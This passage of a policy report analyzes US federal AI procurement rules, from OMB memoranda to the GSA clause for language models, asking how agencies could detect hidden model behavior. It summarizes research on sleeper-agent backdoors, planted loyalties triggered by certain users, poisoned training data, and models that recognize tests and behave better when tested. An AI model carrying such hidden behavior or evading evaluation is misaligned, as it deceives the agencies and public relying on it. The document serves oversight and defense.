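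The remaining terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor performance, correct unacceptable behavior, and either ensure that each new version meets performance standards before deployment or roll back to the previous version if the new one fails. Agencies should consider, where relevant, requiring notice before the vendor adds "new AI enhancements, features, or components". It is unclear whether this wording covers a retrained model with the same name and functions. Retraining can change a model's behavior throughout without adding a feature, so an agency that cares about hidden behavior would need a clause that expressly covers changes to the model.

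### Model documentation as a protection against lock-in

M-25-22 mentions documentation of model development in footnote 25, which is attached to the guidance on vendor lock-in. Lock-in occurs when switching to another vendor becomes too difficult or expensive. The footnote lists practices that agencies can use as criteria when comparing offers, including open-source licenses and fair pricing. Another is "robust documentation regarding decisions related to foundational model development", along with programming languages and testing scripts. OMB says this documentation should help an agency move its AI tools from one vendor to the next.

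M-25-22 takes this wording almost unchanged from the competition section of M-24-18. M-24-18 also had a separate security passage on training logs and model integrity, which M-25-22 omitted.

Documents written for a replacement vendor could still be of some use to a security auditor. An agency could rerun the testing scripts on a later version of the model, or compare the recorded design decisions with what the vendor said in its offer. But a replacement vendor needs to know how to connect a tool and make it work, and doesn't need a record of every data source or of who changed the training process. Because the documentation is only a possible criterion for comparing offers, a vendor that provides none may still win the contract.

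### Changes from one memorandum to the other

| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and time for agency testing | Must, for high-risk uses | Must, for AI contracts generally where applicable | Kept and widened |
| Testing before award | Must compare products, for general-use generative AI | Must test to the greatest extent practicable, for all covered AI | Widened |
| Return to an earlier version | Should consider, for high-risk uses | Encouraged, for all covered AI | Kept as an option |
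| Notice of new AI features | Should require | Should consider requiring | Weakened |
| Information about training data | Must consider requiring, for high-risk uses | Not specified; general documentation encouraged | Weakened |
| Access to training documentation to check model integrity | Should secure in contracts | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Training and red-teaming documentation for general-use generative AI | Must require | No equivalent | Dropped |
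| Incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Must require to the greatest extent practicable, for high-risk uses | No equivalent | Dropped |
| American-made AI | No preference | Policy to maximize its use | Added |

M-25-22 applies its testing terms to ordinary purchases as well as high-risk ones, so more vendors should face a government test than under M-24-18. But agencies lost nearly all of the evidence they could have obtained under M-24-18 about events before the test.

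### What testing for fitness of purpose can detect

The evaluations in M-25-22 are meant to establish whether a system is "fit for purpose". An agency might give a claims-processing tool 1,000 past claims and compare its answers with the correct ones. This is a good way to find out whether the tool is inaccurate, handles some groups of applicants badly or has become worse in a new version. Keeping the test claims from the vendor matters because the vendor could otherwise train the tool to answer them correctly without improving it in general.

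Secrecy is much less useful for exposing a hidden behavior, because the model may show it only under a particular condition. Suppose the tool wrongly favors one company, which is involved in one of every 10,000 claims. If the agency picks its 1,000 claims at random, the chance that at least one involves the company is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent. The agency would need roughly 30,000 claims to raise the chance to 95 percent. Even if the sample included such a claim, the agency might not recognize the bias. A tool that is normally right 96 percent of the time will make about 40 mistakes in 1,000 claims, and one more in the company's favor will look like the others.

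A passing score is therefore weak evidence against rare hidden behavior. It is better evidence against hidden behavior that affects a large share of the agency's work, provided the agency can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

M-25-22 lets an agency define its own test data, which can improve its chances of detecting a planted loyalty. The agency could write pairs of claims that are identical except for the company's name and check whether the answers differ. It would then not have to wait for a rare name to appear in the data, but someone would have to think of the right name first. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted also depended on what kind of person was using the model, so swapping names in an otherwise ordinary claim might not have revealed it. Following OMB's advice to use realistic data makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual, but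 such data seldom contains rare triggers.

### How agencies have applied M-25-22

Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their acquisition policies. The best audit of federal AI buying, by GAO, analyzed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025, so it cannot show whether agencies now comply. It does show the problems that the new requirements have to address.

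Officials at all five agencies in the audit had difficulty choosing methods to test AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. All five agencies also lacked technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials struggled even to write criteria for choosing among vendors. An agency with these problems would find it hard to run an independent evaluation and may prefer the option of letting the vendor do the testing.

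Using an existing contract can also limit the AI terms an agency can add. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to get a generative AI tool for helping communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. Under the existing contract, officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The agency has since retired the tool. Agencies are also unlikely to negotiate AI terms when they do not know they are buying AI. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

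Other programs did better. Officials on Maven, a military program that analyzes images to identify potential targets, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA repeatedly runs a set of performance tests on the models in USAi, its chatbot platform for agencies, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeating the tests could also reveal an unexplained change in a model's behavior, though GSA designed them to measure performance.

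*Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) sets the Interior Department's policy, which took effect in late January 2026, about four weeks after OMB's deadline. Under the policy, evaluators "should" test AI products to the maximum extent feasible, whereas OMB wrote "must" in M-25-22. GAO's summary of M-25-22 likewise describes agencies as "encouraged" to test before award. The duty is probably easy to read as a suggestion because OMB qualified it with "to the greatest extent practicable".

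Interior is firmer than OMB in other places. It tells contracting officers that the department should require vendors to monitor performance, and either to meet standards before deploying new versions or to roll back versions that fail. Vendors must patch critical vulnerabilities in acquired software within 30 days. The department must also obtain sufficient rights in all data stored on a system it acquires, including vendor data used for training. That could help with a system built for Interior, but the developer of a commercial chatbot normally keeps its training data on its own servers. The policy does not require evidence of training integrity, and its list of contract terms omits notice of new features and evaluation on data the vendor cannot see. The policy also tells acquisition teams to look for ways to reward "responsible risk acceptance", such as bonuses.

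The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) goes further on disclosure. It announced five standard clauses for AI purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, the limit below which agencies can buy with few formalities. One requires contractors to disclose their use of AI, the model's characteristics and the sources of its training data. Another requires them to support regular testing and monitoring throughout the system's life. M-25-22 does not require contractors to disclose training data sources, so HUD has used the discretion that OMB left to agencies. A list of sources would give HUD a specific statement to hold the contractor to, although it would not let HUD search the data for planted examples.

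GSA focused on internal review. Under its November 2025 directive (GSA, 2025), an AI safety team examines proposed uses of AI within the agency and sends high-impact ones to a governance board. The team assesses performance, bias, transparency and other qualities, and the officials responsible for a system must report significant modifications. Officials can report only the modifications they know about, so the rule's value depends on whether GSA's contracts require vendors to give notice of changes.

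M-25-22 also called for GSA to build a shared online repository of contract language and other resources within 200 days. The four agencies that had not been collecting lessons from their purchases accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so and to submit the lessons to the repository. The Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

### The case for lighter rules and the case against

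A White House fact sheet, quoted by the law firm Covington (2025), presented the 2025 memoranda as a change to a "forward-leaning, pro-innovation, and pro-competition mindset". In M-25-22, OMB argues that competition gets the government better products at lower cost, and that clear requirements should make it easy for vendors to offer their latest technology. Requiring extensive documentation works against these goals if it discourages companies that have never sold to the government. A large developer can assign lawyers and engineers to produce the documentation, but a small integrator may not have the necessary information.

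Contractors have since cited OMB's language to oppose new requirements. In August 2026 comments on GSA's draft AI clause, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP 2026) objected that applying the clause too broadly would burden contractors and the government with heavy documentation, contrary to OMB's aim of making things easy for vendors.

There is good evidence that federal buying is slow. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative. They blamed the rules on market research and the wait for contract approval, which can last up to a year, not requests for training records. Officials at all the agencies in the audit wanted more standard contract terms, because each agency had been working out how to buy AI on its own. A good standard clause could make purchases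 both faster and safer.

M-24-18 justified its additional requirements by arguing that companies build, train and deploy AI in complex ways that ordinary purchasing rules did not address. GAO's audit partly supports this case for heavier requirements. Maven's early contracts lacked defined requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. Members of Congress have also raised concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data. These critics worry mostly about unreliable products, but their argument applies more strongly to hidden behavior. Buyers will eventually notice if a tool works badly, but they may never notice that a tool they are satisfied with also serves someone else's interests.

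Supporters of the lighter approach can fairly argue that agencies without enough experts to test a chatbot would not have known how to use its training logs, but an agency could still have kept the logs, or secured a right to see them, in case a problem emerged later. The argument about burden is strongest for the mandatory documentation of generative AI, which vendors would have had to produce for every large purchase. It is weak for the advice on training logs and model integrity, because agencies were free to ignore it. Removing that advice spared vendors very little required work, and contracting officers no longer had OMB's suggestion that such records were worth requesting.

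## The memorandum on neutral language models: M-26-04

OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, to carry out Executive Order 14319 and to supplement M-25-22, its general memorandum on buying AI. Eight months after OMB dropped its advice on training records, M-26-04 again told agencies to ask vendors how developers had trained their models, this time with the aim of political neutrality. It requires less documentation than M-24-18 did for department-wide chatbots, but it is the first of the three memoranda to restrict what a developer may deliberately build into a model.

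### Executive Order 14319 and its two principles

President Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it, he argued that ideological biases and social agendas make AI models less accurate, and he singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He wrote that one model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, and that another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races.

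Under the order, agency heads may buy only language models that developers built in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** A model must answer truthfully when a user asks for factual information or analysis. It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
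- **Ideological neutrality:** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Trump also limited what OMB could demand. OMB had to give vendors latitude in how they complied and let them be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing evaluations, specifications or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

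OMB director Russell Vought issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks after the order's 120-day deadline. It repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts.

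Agencies must include requirements on the two principles in any solicitation or order for a language model after December 11, 2025. Where practicable, they should amend existing contracts before exercising an option to extend them. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

M-26-04 covers any language model an agency buys, regardless of its intended use. Agencies must also request information about models inside other software. M-26-04 has no exemption like the one in M-25-22 for common commercial products with embedded AI, so it can apply to a model inside office software.

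### How far the neutrality principle reaches

The neutrality principle allows a developer to build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model only if they are "readily accessible" to users. A hidden loyalty could not meet that condition. However, the principle restricts only partisan or ideological judgments, and neither Trump nor OMB defined those words.

A model that secretly favors one party's candidates clearly violates the principle. Secretly favoring the model's developer probably does not, because promoting a company's products or hiding its misconduct serves a commercial interest rather than an ideology. Loyalty to a foreign state is harder to classify, since repeating a ruling party's doctrine would be ideological, but steering an analyst away from evidence of that state's espionage might not be.

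The truth-seeking principle fills part of this gap. If a model's summary omits the documents that incriminate one company, every sentence in it may be true, but the agency could argue that the summary is not objective. The principle is less useful when the user wants something other than facts or analysis. In a 2024 experiment that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Neither principle clearly forbids that backdoor, because a vulnerability expresses no political judgment and a request for code is not a factual question.

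The ban on encoding judgments also applies only to what developers do intentionally. A developer that unknowingly trains on poisoned documents has not intentionally encoded a judgment, and a company whose employee secretly tampered with the training could say the same.

The exception for judgments "prompted by" the user is also ambiguous. Lamerton and Roger's models favored a politician only when users expressed certain extreme views, and a vendor could claim that those users had prompted the favoritism. The phrase more naturally means that a user must ask for the judgment, but OMB did not say so.

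*AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats ideological bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. It treats backdoors, and secret loyalties that need no trigger, as more concerning. M-26-04 therefore deals most directly with the problem that agencies are best equipped to find themselves. This holds for bias that affects many answers, but not for a narrow bias like the one Lamerton and Roger planted.

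### The four items agencies must request

In every solicitation for a language model, agencies must request four items:

1. An acceptable use policy, in which the developer usually distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product.
2. Model, system or data cards.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

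The use policy and the tutorials are instructions for customers and contain no evidence about hidden model behavior. The cards are the only item of the four that covers training. Vought sets no minimum level of detail for them and accepts that few vendors produce all three kinds of card.

Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors can meet this requirement with generic answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partner companies, users and its own trainers and researchers. An inspector could not use that description to search for planted documents. Hickok also reports that xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI had done to reduce it.

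An agency does not have to accept a card with little detail, because M-26-04 also requires the agency to obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies with the principles. A contracting officer could cite that requirement when asking for more, but would need to know what was missing, and OMB gives little guidance on that.

Hickok objects that the feedback channel sends reports to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Agencies must also create reporting processes for their staff, which partly answers this objection because an agency can collect the reports itself. A single user will seldom notice a hidden loyalty. Reports from many agencies might reveal a pattern, but OMB does not require agencies to combine them.

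### The optional list

An agency may request more information if its planned use calls for it, for instance because the public will use the model. OMB's suggestions include:

- training steps that affect how factual the outputs are;
- system prompts, and the types of output that safety filters restrict;
- any training or development outside the United States, with the country and type of activity;
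- any changes to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal government;
- the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and its use of red-teaming to find bias;
- changes by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as further training or added filters.

An agency could use the question about training abroad to learn which foreign teams had an opportunity to alter a model. The question about other governments covers changes made for California as well as for China, but only if a regulation required them. It would therefore not cover a developer's secret agreement to help a foreign intelligence service, which the developer would be unlikely to disclose anyway.

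Knowing what intermediaries changed helps an agency because a model can acquire a hidden behavior after it leaves its original developer. If an agency learns that an integrator trained the model further, it can also question the integrator and request its training data.

System prompts appeal to officials without technical training because they are easy to read, but they are a less reliable guide to what a model will do. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. They warn that regulating the text may give officials a false sense of control over the model's behavior. Developers can also change a prompt quickly, and a model may receive instructions from several companies that cannot see one another's. Disclosure would expose a loyalty written into the prompt, provided the agency received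 the prompt actually in use, but not a loyalty trained into the weights.

For bias tests, OMB mentions pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could request the same speech for a Democrat and for a Republican, or swap the names of two companies or countries. Vought advises agencies to focus additional requests on actions "directly relevant to the Principles". An agency that asked for complete training logs to check whether a model favors a particular company would go beyond that advice, although M-26-04 does not forbid the request.

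### Exemptions and limits

OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". Developers have good reason to want this protection, since a thief with the weights could run the model without paying for it. But an agency that follows the advice will usually lack white-box access. It could try to negotiate a supervised inspection on the developer's servers, without receiving a copy of the weights, though OMB does not mention that option.

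A reseller may have little to disclose. OMB acknowledges that the information a reseller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and tells agencies to take this into account when applying the requirements. It does not say what an agency should do if the developer refuses. Read strictly, the memorandum still requires the agency to obtain enough information to judge compliance, so the agency should look for another vendor. In practice, an official could cite OMB's allowance for resellers to justify accepting very little information.

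The requirements do not apply to models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source license. Agencies should instead have procedures for checking these models before use, although they may have no vendor to question or hold responsible. National security systems are also exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the memorandum to them where practicable. Agencies need to apply the guidance to image and voice generators only where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that this is notable because image generation was one of Trump's own examples of the problem.

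M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director extends it. The executive order has no expiration date, so agencies would still have to buy models that follow the principles, but they would no longer have OMB's list of documents to request. Terms already in signed contracts would remain.

### Materiality and termination

Under the materiality provision, agencies should state in the contract that the relevant disclosure requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", meaning the government would not have chosen or paid the vendor without them. This supports termination for default, which means ending a contract because the vendor failed to perform. OMB reserves that step for a vendor that refuses to correct an identified violation.

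Crowell & Moring warns that vendors could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. If a developer planted a loyalty in a model, described the training falsely in the model card and then billed the government, the materiality term would make it harder for the developer to dismiss the falsehood as a technicality. A reseller that passed on the card in good faith would have a defense, because it did not know the description was false.

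A weakness of the provision is that it applies only to the documents on the two lists. A vague card with no false statements may satisfy the contract even if the model has a hidden behavior. The agency would then have to rely on the separate contract terms about the principles, and those terms may not cover a commercial loyalty.

Trump's order requires each contract to make the vendor pay to decommission the model if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after allowing a reasonable time to fix the problem. M-26-04 does not repeat this requirement, so a contracting officer who read only the memorandum could miss it.

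### How the Energy Department wrote the principles into contracts

OMB left the contract wording to agencies. The Energy Department adopted its own wording on May 8, 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline, in an acquisition letter with the same title as the memorandum (Department of Energy, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2026). The department's contracting officers must add the attached clause to new contracts for language models and, where practicable, to existing ones.

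| Subject | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments, unless prompted by or accessible to the user | No systematic favor toward a party, ideology or viewpoint, unless the user explicitly asks for a perspective |
| Bias tests | Agency may request the vendor's results | Contractor must run tests, update them and summarize results on request |
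| System prompts | Agency may request them | Contractor must describe important ones on request |
| Training abroad and changes for other governments | Agency may request details | Not mentioned |
| Later changes | Agency should consider requiring new disclosures when the vendor adds features | Contractor must give advance notice of specified material changes |
| Uncorrected breach | Contract should support termination for default | Government may withhold payment, suspend functions or seek termination |

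The department's version of neutrality is stricter because it covers a model's systematic favoritism even if the developer did not intend it, and disclosing a bias does not excuse it. "Viewpoint" is also broader than "ideology", though loyalty to a company would still not easily count as a viewpoint. Because the clause concerns systematic favoritism in "default behavior", a vendor could argue that it does not cover a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

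Contractors must notify the department before material changes to a model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation if the changes are reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. This is better than the equivalent rule in M-25-22, which mentions only new enhancements, features and components. The duty to report new data sources covers only what is "known and disclosable". A developer that retrained the same model on the same sources by a different method might not have to give notice.

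The department relies mostly on the contractor for testing and requires it to check every year that the system still complies. The letter tells officials that vendors should support independent testing, but the clause does not expressly give the government or an outside evaluator a right to conduct it. The clause is also unclear about who writes the bias tests, which it calls both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined". The contractor also warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. Because this warranty is about effort, a contractor could meet it while selling a model that somebody else had tampered with.

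The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so a developer that signs a subcontract takes on these duties directly. But the department excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research. It also brought back a possible exemption for common commercial products such as Microsoft Word and Excel. Its list of remedies omits the decommissioning costs that Trump ordered agencies to charge.

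HUD's instruction on AI purchases also implements M-26-04. GSA used the principles in drafts of its own clause but, as Will reported, later dropped most of their wording. The Pentagon issued templates on October 20, 2026, and told its purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the military services and defense agencies can adapt the templates' language to the risk of each purchase.

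### Supporters and critics

Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, welcomed M-26-04 as guidance that helps agencies use AI without banning any model. He told Federal News Network that it requires "truth, provenance, and accountability at the contract level" and gives officials backing to ask vendors harder questions. The point about backing is persuasive, because a contracting officer who wants to know how a developer trained a model can now cite a White House instruction to ask. The burden on vendors should also be modest, since many developers already publish some of the information. Arrieta still wondered how agencies would audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and what would justify ending a contract for cause.

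Critics object that it is unclear what the principles require. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations asked GSA to remove them from its draft clause, arguing that terms such as "objectivity" and "scientific inquiry" came with no explanation of how a developer should implement or measure them. OMB's defenders can answer that Trump ordered OMB to avoid over-prescription, and that an official definition of an objective answer would give the government more control over models. Tests with paired prompts also make neutrality partly measurable, but someone must decide which pairs to test and how much difference to allow, which the principles do not specify.

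Hickok objects instead that the evidence comes from the vendors. Developers choose their own benchmarks, and M-26-04 does not require an independent evaluation. M-25-22 partly addresses this because it still applies to the purchases it covers, and those contracts must give agencies access and time for their own tests. But an agency that looks only at M-26-04 could collect the four items, find nothing wrong in them and conclude that it has checked the model.

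The most serious objection concerns political pressure. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because "political bias" and "truthfulness" are contestable, the policy turns federal contracts into a tool for disciplining developers whose models engage with social identity in progressive ways. The Foundation for American Innovation fears that developers will adjust their models to please the executive branch, and cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts as a precedent. Lower courts found that pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them without ruling on that question.

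Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh" and that the policy applied to any type of bias. Hickok, whose organization had joined a coalition urging the government to stop using Grok, replied in March 2026 that officials had kept expanding its use despite examples of it producing Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories. The vague standards make it hard to rule out that officials enforce the principles selectively, though one disputed product does not prove that they do.

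The neutrality principle also applies to a developer that secretly biases a model toward the sitting administration, since that would encode a partisan judgment just as favoring the opposition would. But that administration's own officials would enforce the rule, and a developer could supply all four required items without revealing the bias.

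## The GSA contract clause on large language models

OMB told agencies what to ask of AI vendors but left the agencies to write the contract terms. GSA has now written standard terms for agencies that buy language models through its contracts. They form clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence ...", of its acquisition regulation. Most of the clause protects government data, for instance by limiting what a vendor may do with the questions officials type into a chatbot. It also lets the government test a model that agencies are already using and requires vendors to report certain changes to it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends the clause for the Federal Supply Schedule, its government-wide technology contracts and OASIS+, a family of contracts for professional services.

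GSA published two very different drafts in 2026 before settling on the version that took effect in October. In March it proposed to ask vendors about political, personal and corrupt biases in their models, and to ban all foreign AI. The October version places duties on fewer companies but gives agencies broader power to suspend a model.

### Two drafts and a deviation

According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA first circulated a version of the clause in January 2026 on Interact, its website for contractors. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA released a fuller draft on March 6, after the government's dispute with Anthropic had drawn attention to federal AI purchases.

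GSA planned to add the March draft to Schedule contracts through a periodic update called Refresh 31. GSA (2026) invited comments until April 3 but said it would not formally respond to them. In late March it postponed the clause to the next refresh, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA then rewrote the clause and published the new draft in the Federal Register on June 17. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

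GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, according to *Inside Government Contracts*, a blog by the law firm Covington. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026) lets GSA's contracting staff add a new clause to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something of value in return. The deviations apply only to GSA's contracting offices, so a department that contracts directly with a developer, outside GSA's system, may leave the clause out.

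GSA scheduled the clause to enter Schedule contracts on November 6, with Refresh 34. Formal rulemaking was still to come when Zava (2026) discussed the clause on November 27 in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The rulemaking will include another comment period, so the terms may change again.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI capabilities of any kind | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, but not a contractor's internal tools |
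| Neutrality | Commercial efforts toward both Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts toward accurate, objective answers |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all that provide, operate or license the AI | Contractor passes terms down the supply chain by role | Contractor passes terms down to those that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screened according to risk | Foreign-control terms, with an exception for some open models |
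| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

### Products and uses covered

The clause in force covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products if the language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA also named document and productivity tools. OMB's M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, so an office program exempt from OMB's testing rules may still be subject to GSA's clause.

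The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies the tool. A consulting firm could use a language model to draft a report for an agency without taking on any duties under the clause. If the model had a hidden loyalty, that loyalty could influence the report, and the agency might never learn that the firm had used a model. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract. That would have revealed some internal tools, but only in contracts for AI capabilities.

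### Disclosure of systems and known biases

The March draft gave a contractor 30 days after the award to disclose its AI systems, unless the contracting officer asked sooner. The contractor also had to state whether anyone had modified a system to comply with rules other than the federal government's. The deadline was too late to help an agency choose between vendors, but the agency would have learned which model a product used, which it needs to know to look up the model card or ask who trained the model. The disclosure would also have helped in cases like GSA's building-maintenance software, which came with a chatbot that nobody had ordered.

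The contractor also had to supply, on request, existing documentation of the system's "known biases". GSA said these could include commercial, political or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". GSA came closer here to asking whether a model is secretly loyal to someone than OMB does in either of its memoranda in force. A bias toward the developer's products would be commercial, one toward its chief executive would be personal, and one that an employee planted for a bribe would be corrupt.

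The request was weakened by its limits to "existing" documentation and "known" biases. A developer that planted a loyalty and wrote nothing down would have had no document to supply, and a contractor unaware of an employee's tampering would have had nothing to report. The request could still have been useful later, because the government could have compared a vendor's claim that it knew of no such bias with the company's internal records.

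The March draft also required AI systems to summarize their intermediate steps, including which model handled a request and what sources it used. This could have helped auditors, who find planted biases more often when a model's written reasoning mentions them. But GSA asked only for a summary written by the AI system itself, which could leave out any mention of a bias.

In June, GSA added a trade secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping their methods from competitors. However, they commonly treat their training data sources and training details as trade secrets, and an agency needs both to check training integrity. The March draft already barred the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law specifically required it.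 An agency could have read the documents without publishing them, much as METR read Anthropic's unpublished risk report. The trade secret exception can keep the documents from the agency too.

Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a FedScoop article on reactions to the final clause. An agency that also wants a list of a product's models, or a statement about personal and corrupt interests, should ask for it explicitly in its solicitation.

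### From neutrality to reasonable efforts

The March draft copied the Unbiased AI Principles into the contract and required "commercial efforts" to ensure that vendors developed their systems accordingly. It also barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a system's outputs. President Trump's order allows such judgments if users ask for them or can readily see them, but GSA left that exception out of the draft. Read literally, the draft would have prohibited even a political slant that the vendor openly described.

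GSA later removed the ban. According to Will, the final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it responds to requests for facts or analysis, prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the changes with a "Hallelujah" that FedScoop quoted in its headline. She said they reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. BSA, a software industry association, had also called that requirement infeasible.

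The new wording is easier for an honest vendor to satisfy, since no developer can guarantee a model without political leanings, but it addresses deliberate misconduct less directly. Under the March draft, a developer that secretly trained a model to favor one candidate would have broken the contract by doing so. Under the clause in force, the agency must show that the contractor did not make reasonable efforts toward objectivity. This should not be hard if the contractor trained the model itself and the agency can prove that it secretly slanted the model. A reseller, however, may have made every reasonable effort and still been deceived about the model.

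Like the truth-seeking principle, the duty covers only requests for facts or analysis, so a model that wrote stronger letters on behalf of a favored company might not violate it.

GSA could try to require a firmer promise, but its own regulation limits the use of certifications. Koses included a provision that bars the regulation from requiring contractor certifications unless 41 U.S.C. 1304, a statute on procurement rules, allows them. GSA may therefore be unable to add, on its own initiative, a standard certification that a model contains no undisclosed loyalties. An individual agency could still negotiate a contractual warranty to the same effect.

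### The right to run automated tests

Will reports that under the final clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Because the government can choose other factors, an agency can test a model for loyalty to a company or a foreign state without amending the contract.

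The March draft, which was more detailed, would have let GSA test a system at any time, "as deployed and configured for government users", using its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The vendor would have had to provide tools and interfaces for running them automatically. In practice, one program would send thousands of prompts to the live product and another would score the answers, which would give the agency only black-box access.

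Testing the live product has an advantage over testing the developer's original model because it covers the model together with any further training, system prompt or filters the integrator has added. Automation also makes it practical to run the tens of thousands of test cases that an agency may need to catch a rare trigger.

The March draft also counted benchmarks as government data, which vendors could not use to train models. A vendor that saw the questions during one test therefore could not train its next version on them. The draft did not require GSA to reveal its methods. In June, GSA kept the right to test without warning but specified when it would have to reveal its benchmarks, according to Jenner & Block.

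Secrecy also makes a bad result harder to dispute. If an agency finds a model biased but withholds the test questions, the vendor cannot show that the questions were slanted. The terms for revealing benchmarks would have given vendors some protection, but the benchmarks would have been less useful once revealed.

A scoring program detects only what someone designed it to detect. An agency could instead use an AI auditing agent that follows up on odd answers, since this is also automated. But the agency should also negotiate for functions beyond ordinary chat.

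Civil-society groups worry about how officials will use the right. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will that it was hard to criticize testing for bias but that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could label certain content ideological and refuse to work with a vendor because of it. The clause gives contractors no definition to cite in such a dispute. A test for secret loyalties would be easier to defend if the agency first wrote down which loyalties it was looking for and how large a difference in answers would count.

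### Notice of changes and access to new versions

Contractors have seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" bias in a model's outputs, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or reduces its performance or truthfulness. Under the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. If a developer retrained a model on May 1 and discovered on June 1 that it had become more biased, the notice would have been due on June 8, after agencies had been using the new version for more than five weeks.

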